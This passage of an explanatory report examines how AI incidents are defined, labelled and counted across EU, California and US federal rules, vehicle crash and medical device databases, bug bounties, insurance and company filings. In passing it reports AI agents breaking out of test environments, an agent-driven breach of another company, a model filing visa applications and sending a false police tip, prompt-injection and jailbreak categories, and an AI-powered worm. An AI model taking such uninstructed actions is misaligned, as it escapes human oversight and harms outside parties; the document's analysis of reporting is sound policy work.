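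The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies set up channels for companies to share information about both.

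This definition classifies events by what the agent did, while the EU's categories and most of California's depend on who was harmed. The visa applications probably qualify, since the model left its practice environment, and so does the Hugging Face breach. The breach was a control incident for OpenAI because its own agents were the source, and a conventional cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face because its systems were the target. If both companies reported it, a count that combined the two categories would include the breach twice.

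The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker's instructions, such as a prompt injection, are the primary cause. EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, would therefore not be a control incident even if it had succeeded against a real customer. Mixed cases are harder to classify. If an agent reads a malicious web page and then does far more than the page told it to, investigators have to decide whether the attacker or the agent was the primary cause. As with any single-label rule, their answer will determine which category the event is counted in.

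Deadlines also depend on when a company notices an incident. During another Anthropic test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU's from when a provider becomes aware of one. Even if a false tip had met the reporting threshold, neither period would have begun until about two months after the tip was sent. Monthly totals based on reporting dates would have counted this July event in the autumn.

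### One event, several EU reports

The same event can also be reportable under several laws. In the EU, these include the AI Act, NIS2 (general cybersecurity), the GDPR (data protection) and DORA (digital security of banks and other financial firms). Each has its own definition of a reportable event.

Suppose an attacker tricks a bank's AI loan system into revealing thousands of applicants' files and the system then breaks down. The bank might report a major technical failure to its financial supervisor under DORA and a personal data breach to the privacy authority under the GDPR. A cloud company that runs the system might report to a cybersecurity authority under NIS2. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the provider of the loan system might also have to report a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If all four reports were filed with different authorities, adding up the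 authorities' totals would count one incident four times.

The Commission tried to limit this in draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025. Companies that already have an equivalent reporting duty under another law, such as NIS2, DORA or the medical device rules, would report to the AI Act authorities only if the incident affected fundamental rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A&O Shearman, another law firm, lists discriminatory loan decisions and privacy violations among the incidents financial firms would still have to report. The guidance would remove the extra report if the loan system merely broke down, but not for the leak, because privacy violations would remain reportable under both laws.

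In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could submit its information once and have it passed to the authorities responsible under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR and DORA. Saving this work would matter most in the first hours after an attack, when the same few people have to repair the systems and fill in the forms.

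A shared entry point wouldn't by itself fix the statistics, because each authority would still apply its own definition and keep its own record. The bank and the cloud company would also still file separately, because the law requires each of them to report. To avoid double-counting, the authorities would need to give each event one number and use it in all their records, much as CVE gives each security flaw one number that everyone can use.

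California's law instead provides that the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule or guidance document in place of the state's own requirements if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard. The federal process is still being designed, and the October practices use a definition quite unlike California's.

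### Should governments lower the threshold?

One reason to set a high threshold for reporting is that regulators have limited staff. In July 2026, the EU unit responsible for enforcing the rules on the most capable models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. If ten developers each sent it ten near misses a week, it would receive 5,200 reports a year, or about 144 per person, on top of its other work. A report about a dangerous model could wait behind hundreds about minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file. In California, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

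Wider reporting duties could also make reports less honest. A candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to people trying to prevent the next incident. A company that has to report every near miss might tell its engineers to write less down.

The case for a lower threshold is that authorities should learn of dangers before they cause harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as the first aim of reporting, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns early. But the Act's definition covers only events that have already done damage, so these reports can protect later victims but not the first ones.

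OpenAI's experience supports this argument. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, including models breaking out of their test environments. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell a regulator about those signs before its agents reached another company. But a duty to report works only if somebody at the company recognises a near miss, and OpenAI failed to act on signs it already had. The regulator would also have had only weeks to respond.

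State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said this, so an independent opinion would be useful.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to limiting laws such as New York's to developers of models that took enormous computing power to train. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see what happens when people run it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang want the reporting duty to cover companies throughout the supply chain, with risk criteria based on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. If they are right, lowering the harm threshold only for frontier developers would still leave many incidents unreported.

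Governments can require companies to record more than they report, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The Code of Practice already works partly this way. Hennis notes that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but the Code mentions them three times, and there they feed into developers' own risk assessments and can force a developer to reassess its safety framework. Regulators could ask for these records when something goes wrong instead of reading them all as they arrive. But a regulator wouldn't know when to ask, and nobody outside the company would see a pattern across several developers.

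Any government that lowers its reporting threshold will record more incidents, even if AI systems behave as they did before. Suppose a state receives 5 reports of harm one year, then starts counting near misses and receives 5 reports of harm and 60 of near misses the next. If it published only the total, incidents would appear to have risen thirteenfold. The federal practices avoid this in principle because they define control incidents and near misses separately. California's yearly summary could likewise report deception separately, which is its only category that doesn't require harm.

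## What do crash and medical device reports show about exclusive labels?

Carmakers and medical device companies were already reporting failures of AI products to US agencies when the EU and California wrote their AI laws. Both reporting systems put each record under one main label, so they show how exclusive labels work in practice.

### Which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order sorts crashes by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver assistance system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a person has to watch the road the whole time.

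The order names 106 companies that must report, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers, suppliers and operators of driverless fleets, but not car owners or independent dealers. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that doesn't report fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

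A crash counts only if the system was on, or someone was trying to turn it on, at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A fatal crash is still a driver assistance crash if the driver turned the assistance system off 20 seconds earlier, because the label shows which system was in use during that period, not what caused the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
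|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
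| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | Report the next month if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A crash that meets several of these conditions still needs only one report, so the overlap doesn't inflate the total. But the two groups have different reporting thresholds, so if a robotaxi and a privately owned Tesla each scrape a parked car and cause $1,500 of damage, only the robotaxi's crash enters the data.

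### Wrong and missing labels

The two groups are mutually exclusive by definition, but according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some companies have filed driver assistance crashes as automated driving and others have done the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct the records. It also publishes a third file, "Other", for crashes in which the company didn't report the type of system.

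A prototype with a safety driver on board still counts as automated driving if its developer intends the finished version to drive itself. Two cars that need equally close supervision can fall into different groups because their makers have different plans.

Remote control is another difficult case. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla reported four more automated driving crashes, and that one was classified as a remote operator collision. If a person was steering remotely, that crash is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

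Companies also describe the same arrangement differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered "remote". For 2021 to 2024, a search for "none" finds 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's. Including crashes with remote operators raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%.

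### From reports to crashes

Under the original order, one crash could produce several reports. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade group for carmakers, gave the example of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three suppliers. The carmaker and all three suppliers would have to report the same crash. Since the 2025 amendment, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Companies also file a new version of a report when they learn more.

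Jang started with every report on automated driving up to August 2026 and reduced them to distinct crashes:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All reports, including updates | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system verified as engaged | 3,253 |
| Parking lots removed | 3,031 |
| Reports of the same crash merged | 2,668 |

Of the 1,105 records removed, 437 were older versions, 363 were further reports of a crash already in the data, and 305 were outside the study's scope. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared number, and nearly all the merging relied on it. Jang found only five pairs of reports that described the same crash but did not share a number.

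Different analysts can therefore get similar totals. Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, counted 1,493 distinct automated driving crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reports 1,477 for the same months, about 1% fewer.

NHTSA expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the current rules. Electrek (2026) counted a record 207 Tesla crashes in this group in May 2026, after removing older versions of reports. Twelve months at that rate would equal about two thirds of NHTSA's yearly figure.

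NHTSA projects 5,425 automated driving crashes a year, which looks high. Jang read the companies' descriptions and removed events that didn't qualify, which left 1,622 crashes for 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, or fewer than 1,000 a year. Fleets are growing and Jang's criteria are narrower than NHTSA's, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

### Why NHTSA warns against comparing totals

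NHTSA says it did not design the order to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

Manufacturers also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some receive an automatic alert from the car when an airbag deploys, while others hear about a crash only if the owner complains. A company with better data may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars. Even good data links can fail in the worst crashes because, as Senator Markey's office points out, a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the latest amendment for not meaningfully addressing underreporting.

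The amendment also created a break in the data on June 16, 2025. Companies previously had to report crashes involving a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user within one day and send an update within ten days, according to NHTSA. They now have five days to report and have to update the report only if they learn something new. The amendment also added the $1,000 threshold, which excludes many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. A fall in reports after that date could come from the new rules rather than safer driving.

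Even a concrete label like "tow-away" can mislead. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 of the crashes Jang studied, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to fleet operators, who collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however minor the damage. If a serious crash means one with an injury (beyond a complaint of pain), an airbag deployment or any tow, 1,052 of 2,450 crashes qualify. The number falls to 384 if the tow criterion is limited to tows of the other vehicle.

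### Deaths under other headings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report, while doctors and patients can choose to. Each report has one event type, usually death, injury or malfunction.

*Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* defines the labels. "Death" applies if the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, or if the cause of death is unknown. "Injury" covers life-threatening events that cause permanent damage or require treatment to prevent it. "Malfunction" means the device failed to meet its specifications.

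Death and injury are outcomes, but a malfunction can cause either. If a pump stops and the patient dies, both "malfunction" and "death" describe the event, and the rules require "death". A count of malfunctions by event type will therefore leave out the pump's failure.

Reporters don't always follow the rule for classifying deaths. *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database* (Meier, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined reports on two heart devices, Sapien 3 and MitraClip. Reporters had filed 17.5% of patient deaths involving Sapien 3, and 24.7% of those involving MitraClip, under a category other than death.

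*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) covers every kind of device from the end of 1991 to April 2020. A program searched the descriptions for terms such as "patient expired" and flagged 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 under different headings or none. After reading samples of the second group, the researchers estimated that 23% of it, or about 31,552 reports, described a patient's death. The share of all deaths filed in the wrong place is therefore smaller:

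31,552 ÷ (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%

The 17% and 23% figures are easy to confuse. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* states that reporters misclassified nearly a quarter of device-related deaths, which appears to be the 23% figure. It also cites about 83,000 death reports from 2008 to 2017. Correcting that number for a 17% error gives about 100,000, while using 23% gives about 108,000.

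Some of the 31,552 reports may have been classified correctly, because a patient can die of something unrelated to the device. But a misclassified death can have serious consequences, because deaths are the only event type for which the FDA routinely reviews every report. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers submitted over 95% of the reports studied, so the companies choosing the labels often had an interest in the result.

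### Reports on AI-enabled devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 823 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices and 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023.

| Event type | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 857 | 90.9% |
| Injury | 84 | 8.9% |
| Death | 2 | 0.2% |

Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and neither family's account suggested that the device was responsible. Babic and colleagues consider both labels wrong, so the correct number of deaths would be zero. Counting deaths by label therefore gives too high a number here, although it gave too low a number in the larger study.

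They also object to a report, labeled "injury," about a heart test that wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The company found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. This example is less convincing, because FDA rules list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event. The label may be correct, but it doesn't show that AI caused the injury.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. A system for identifying microbes has 319 and the glucose monitor has 275. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest product groups have 776 reports, or 82% of the total. No four devices could have more than that, so the table contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. As with crashes, a large number of reports doesn't by itself mean that a product is dangerous.

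Basic facts are often missing too. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 32% lack the date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a location, researchers can't tell whether an AI tool works worse in one hospital than in another.

The FDA's system also has labels for the type of problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses 27 broad problem categories, one of which covers software. These categories separate causes from outcomes better than the event type does, but the software category includes both AI and ordinary programs.

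### AI failures that fit no label

Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 5% of cancers in its first year and 10% in its third. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, that is 50 more missed cases. Each case looks like the errors everyone expected from the start, so no doctor has an obvious reason to report a malfunction. Someone would have to compare many results to see the decline.

Babic and colleagues describe two ways a tool can get worse without any change to the device. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes. In covariate shift, the patient population changes, for example when a hospital uses a tool trained on younger men to assess older ones. The FDA's database has no way to record either as an adverse event.

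A badly calibrated tool is also hard to report. If it estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who is healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, the estimate is wrong. Each report concerns one event, so this failure has no natural place in the database. The same is true of a tool that performs worse for one ethnic group, or gives very different answers for two similar patients.

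Adding these failures as new event types wouldn't help much, because they are properties of a tool's performance over time. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. These updates would produce measurements rather than incidents, so it would make little sense to add them to a count of deaths and malfunctions.

### What a duty to report adds

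In a voluntary database, a company may have no recorded incidents because its products are safe or because nobody wrote about them. Under NHTSA's order, if a named company files no reports, it either knew of no reportable crash or broke the rules. NHTSA can check this against police reports, news stories and complaints. The order also captures minor crashes that no journalist would cover.

Fixed questions can also record facts that a written account leaves out. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Among 112 crashes in which the report form recorded an airbag deployment, the model classified 20 as ones where a reasonable person would not have called, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. An editor working only from the text would not have known about the airbag either.

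Language models make this kind of reporting harder. A crash happens at a particular time, and the car's data usually show whether the automated system was on. A chatbot's bad financial advice may cause a loss months later, after the user has also consulted a friend and a website. A rule like the 30-second rule could not reliably link the loss to the advice.

"Malfunction" is also harder to define for a general-purpose model. A glucose monitor has a stated purpose and a required accuracy, but people use the same chatbot to write fiction and to ask about medicines. An invented fact is a serious failure in an answer about medicines but may be what the user wanted in a story.

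*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning about crash totals to other AI systems, since a model with more users can accumulate more failures without being less reliable. For cars, researchers can divide crashes by miles travelled if the operator publishes the mileage. For language models, it isn't clear what to divide by. Suppose two assistants have each had ten million conversations. The first has 60 incidents and a million users, and the second has 40 incidents and half a million users. The first has fewer incidents per user but more per conversation.

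## Do incident counts and category limits change what gets funded and fixed?

A category's limits can decide whether someone who finds an AI flaw earns a reward or whether an insurer covers a loss. There is much less evidence that the number of incidents in a category changes what companies repair or governments fund.

An effect is documented if a named document shows that a label or count shaped a decision. It is plausible if the people deciding had a reason to use the label or count but nobody has shown that they did. It is absent if researchers looked for it and did not find it.

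### Which flaws earn a bounty?

Categories affect payment most directly in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each programme's rules list the kinds of flaw that qualify, so a flaw's label can determine whether the finder gets paid.

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. About 40% offered rewards for reporting flaws, and 36% had no public channel for reporting them. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude some of the main types of flaw.

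| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Less than 4% of the companies in the sample have policies that explicitly accept reports of prompt injection. Only 14 policies mention it, and 10 of those accept it. Some of the other companies accept it without saying so. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

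Acceptance doesn't guarantee payment either, since 16% of the companies take reports under a formal policy but offer no money. Only 33 programmes published their rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Eight companies excluded problems with too little demonstrable effect on security, and seven excluded behaviour they expect from a model. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that engineers can't directly fix problems with a model's behaviour, and it takes reports of such problems through a separate, unpaid channel. Anthropic was more optimistic and expanded its bounty programme to cover its models' safeguards.

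These categories overlap, so whether a report is accepted can depend on what the tester calls the problem. Suppose a tester writes a message that makes a shopping assistant ignore its instructions and reveal another customer's orders. The tester could call this jailbreaking, which 3 of 11 policies accept, or prompt injection, which 10 of 14 accept. The safest label would be unauthorised access to data, which all nine policies that mention it accept.

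HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bounty programmes for many companies, have built the OWASP list into their reporting forms, so finders can select one of its categories. This is a documented use of OWASP's categories, though not of their order. Finders have a reason to select a category that earns a bounty, so a company that starts to reward prompt injection could receive more reports of it even if its products have no more flaws than before.

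Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and attacks with altered inputs made up less than 10%, but several large companies gave them a lot of attention. Companies' own interests explain these priorities better than incident counts do, because a company bears the loss when its model is stolen, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people.

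Companies may still be rewarding the right things despite the mismatch. Journalists notice a chatbot's false accusation more easily than a stolen model, and companies can fix a security flaw before anyone hears of it. Bounties also work poorly for problems that nobody knows how to fix, so Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor these harms rather than pay for every report.

It is documented that labels decide which findings qualify for a reward. They plausibly also affect which flaws companies repair, because people who search for flaws to earn money have less reason to look for ones that pay nothing. Piao and colleagues didn't test this, since they studied policies rather than repairs.

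### Insurance exclusions

Insurers have begun to write AI categories into contracts. Verisk, a company that supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) show that they cover different harms:

| Form | Bodily injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
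|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Not excluded by this form | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 (cover for products and completed work) | Excluded | Not excluded by this form |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her. If the shop's policy includes form CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse the claim, but CG 40 48 alone would not give it grounds to refuse. If the chatbot had instead falsely called her a thief, the insurer could use either form to refuse the claim.

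The definition of generative AI matters just as much. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade group Big "I", the exclusions apply to systems that are trained on data and can "create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits that definition, and a warehouse robot that learned from data to steer around people might too, if a court considered its movements "responses". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read such exclusions.

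Insurers' reasons for wanting the exclusions have little to do with incident databases. The law firm Fenwick explains that older policies didn't make clear whether they covered AI, and that insurers now want to settle the question. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that AI creates kinds of loss nobody had considered. McMullin pointed to lawsuits, and the article cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025.

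That figure counts lawsuits rather than incidents, and the lawsuits only loosely match what the exclusions cover. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases. Another 10% were "personal injury" claims, which in this study means privacy violations and the misuse of personal data rather than physical injuries. A rise in the total is therefore weak evidence about bodily injury and property damage, which two of the three forms exclude.

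The exclusions are a documented case of a category limiting insurance coverage, at least in policy wording. Their effect on claims is harder to judge, because Lam didn't know in July how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead.

### Four of 307 incidents in company filings

Investors also decide where money goes, and companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell them about matters important to an investment. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examines whether AI incidents appear in company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

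The study started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. It excluded most of them because they involved private companies, unnamed people or organisations that couldn't be confidently identified, which left 307 incidents linked to 21 companies. For each incident, the study searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention it found.

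| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, but not the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved in the incident. In the other cases, for example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned investors about chatbots or about false information, but not both.

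Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had cost the company a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, appeared in those rows. These were two of the largest categories in the sample, so a large count alone didn't bring incidents into the filings.

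This doesn't mean companies broke the law. They have to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a chatbot's mistake may have no noticeable effect on a company as large as Alphabet. Companies may also have discussed incidents in places that Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search, such as calls with investors.

The severity of the harm made no detectable difference, but the study could have detected only a very large one. Two of the 42 severe incidents (5%) fell into the first two rows, compared with 4 of the 215 least severe (2%). The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 13% of severe incidents had fallen there.

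The small counts also depend on labels that were difficult to assign. A second reviewer disagreed with all three "legal consequence" labels and put one case in each of the other three categories. After reviewing the cases again, the researchers moved one about General Motors' tracking of drivers into the top row, which would raise that row's count from four to five. Depending on how the other two are labelled, between five and seven of the 307 incidents had a specific mention of the event or its legal consequences.

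Counting general warnings about AI risk would give investors a very different impression from counting disclosed incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Chincholikar and Chawla found no such rise in the disclosure of actual incidents. A fund manager who used mentions of AI risk to track AI failures would mostly be measuring companies' legal concerns.

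### How news attention can look like risk

The OECD describes its monitor as an evidence base for AI policy and says it scans 150,000 news sources and collects more than a million stories a day. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes make up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking share, and the rest attract attention intermittently.

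A category's share of reported incidents can shrink even when the problem doesn't. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 privacy failures every year, and journalists report 100 of them one year and 150 the next. If the monitor's total doubles from 500 to 1,000, privacy's share falls from 20% to 15%. A government that looked at the count would wrongly conclude that privacy failures had risen by half, and one that looked at the share would wrongly conclude that they had become less of a problem.

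An event can also fit more than one theme. For example, a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl fits both synthetic media and child safety. The rule for assigning such events to themes partly determines which theme appears to be growing.

Comparing incidents with all AI news corrects for some of the growth in coverage, but a busy month of product launches would lower the share of incidents without making any AI system safer. On the monitor's website, the OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) described their rate relative to all AI events as stable, though the two statements may cover different periods.

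The AIID has a similar problem. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that its incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but warned that news stories cover only a fraction of the harm. Entry dates can also mislead, because some of the 109 incidents the AIID added from February to April 2026 did not happen in those months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

Databases can also influence the news coverage they depend on. According to Atherton, the *Guardian* took up the AIID's analysis of deepfake fraud. Such articles could plausibly lead other journalists to look for similar frauds, which the database's editors then add. The fraud count could therefore rise partly because an earlier count attracted attention.

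What journalists cover also depends on where they work. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) treats news as a useful source for assessing AI's effects on society, but also examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political outlook. A ranking based mainly on American news could reflect American political disputes as well as the failures of AI systems.

### Do governments and funders use the counts?

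Counts can change how a public body uses its staff. In one documented case, the number of submissions led NIST to decide it would no longer enrich every CVE record. That number mattered as a measure of NIST's workload, not of danger. Labels can also affect how staff are used. For example, the FDA routinely reviews every medical device report labelled as a death.

It is much harder to show that a total from an AI incident database changed a policy. The OECD says policymakers and researchers widely use its monitor, but people can use a database without using its counts. For example, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 article on the OECD's website, links to one record in the monitor to illustrate how AI agents escaped from their test environments. It doesn't use the monitor's totals to judge how likely such escapes are, and argues that policymakers often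 can't estimate this with confidence. It recommends limiting how far harm can spread, which doesn't require an accurate count.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists and other groups want the US government to collect AI incident data in a national database. They compare it with the systems for aviation and medical devices. Their support shows that they expect a count to be useful, but it doesn't show that existing counts have changed any budget.

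Incident counts and category limits could plausibly affect audits, public procurement and research funding, though it is unclear how often they do. A city buying a chatbot could require the supplier to test for each of the ten OWASP risks. The supplier might then spend its testing budget on those ten and neglect persistent memory poisoning, which has no entry of its own. A research funder could cite the number of fraud incidents when setting aside money for deepfake detection.

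Even a funding call that quoted such a number wouldn't prove that the number had changed anything. The funder might have chosen deepfakes first and looked for a statistic afterwards. It would have many sources to choose from, since McGregor's slides for a NIST workshop list about seven bodies that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and many more that track software flaws, breaches and online harms. Better evidence would be an earlier draft with different priorities, or minutes showing that officials changed their minds because of the figure.

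### Lawsuits, politics and single cases

Perhaps lawsuits, politics and a few dramatic events determine priorities, and incident counts hardly matter. The company filings fit this explanation fairly well, because companies reported incidents in them mainly after large losses or legal action. The insurance exclusions do too, since their supporters talk about lawsuits and new kinds of loss.

The debate about AI agents fits this pattern too, since official totals can't have caused the alarm if they didn't include the events behind it. California's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face even though state officials consider it below the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide what to disclose after such breakouts and that governments are demanding change. GovAI adds that the public learned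 of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

A dramatic case can also raise the incident count. According to Matias and Zhang, other AI developers found similar incidents soon after the OpenAI breach became known that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A plot of incidents by discovery date would show a sudden increase, but part of it would come from people checking old records after the breach had drawn political attention.

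Matias and Zhang find another event more worrying. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Yet Matias and Zhang write that the OpenAI breach, not the worm, alarmed people who work on AI policy. If they are right that the worm is the greater danger, a vivid story about a famous company can distort priorities at least as much as an inaccurate incident count.

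Still, dramatic cases don't explain everything. The EU and California adopted their reporting laws before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can only have influenced proposals to change them. Piao and colleagues found that 46 companies made 205 AI-related changes to their bounty rules between 2018 and 2025, a gradual shift that is hard to attribute to one event. Disclosure rules also help explain the filings, because they make large losses and lawsuits more likely to appear whatever companies think of incident counts.

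### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The best test of whether incident counts affect funding would be a change in a category or counting rule while the underlying events stay the same. If budgets then change, the counts probably influenced them; otherwise, other pressures probably matter more.

MITRE's Top 25 list offers a way to test whether counting rules affect spending. CWE-269, which covers mistakes in managing user privileges, fell off the list in 2025 after MITRE changed how it counts narrow labels. Researchers could compare what companies spend on such flaws before and after the change, and do the same for a similar weakness that stayed on the list.

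| Invented annual spending | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-269 | $10 million | $8 million | −$2 million |
| Similar weakness that stayed on the list | $10 million | $11 million | +$1 million |

If spending on both weaknesses would otherwise have risen by $1 million, then leaving the Top 25 list made spending on CWE-269 $3 million lower than it would have been. If lawsuits and dramatic cases set priorities, spending on the two weaknesses should change by about the same amount. That result would apply only to the Top 25, because companies might ignore that list and still follow OWASP's ranking.

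Researchers could make a similar comparison using the dates when companies changed their bounty rules. They could check whether companies that began to reward reports of prompt injection then repaired such flaws faster than companies that hadn't yet changed their rules. Counting reports wouldn't be enough, since a new reward would attract more of them. The researchers would also have to find out why each company changed its rules. If a company had just expanded its security team, that might explain both the new rules and the faster repairs.

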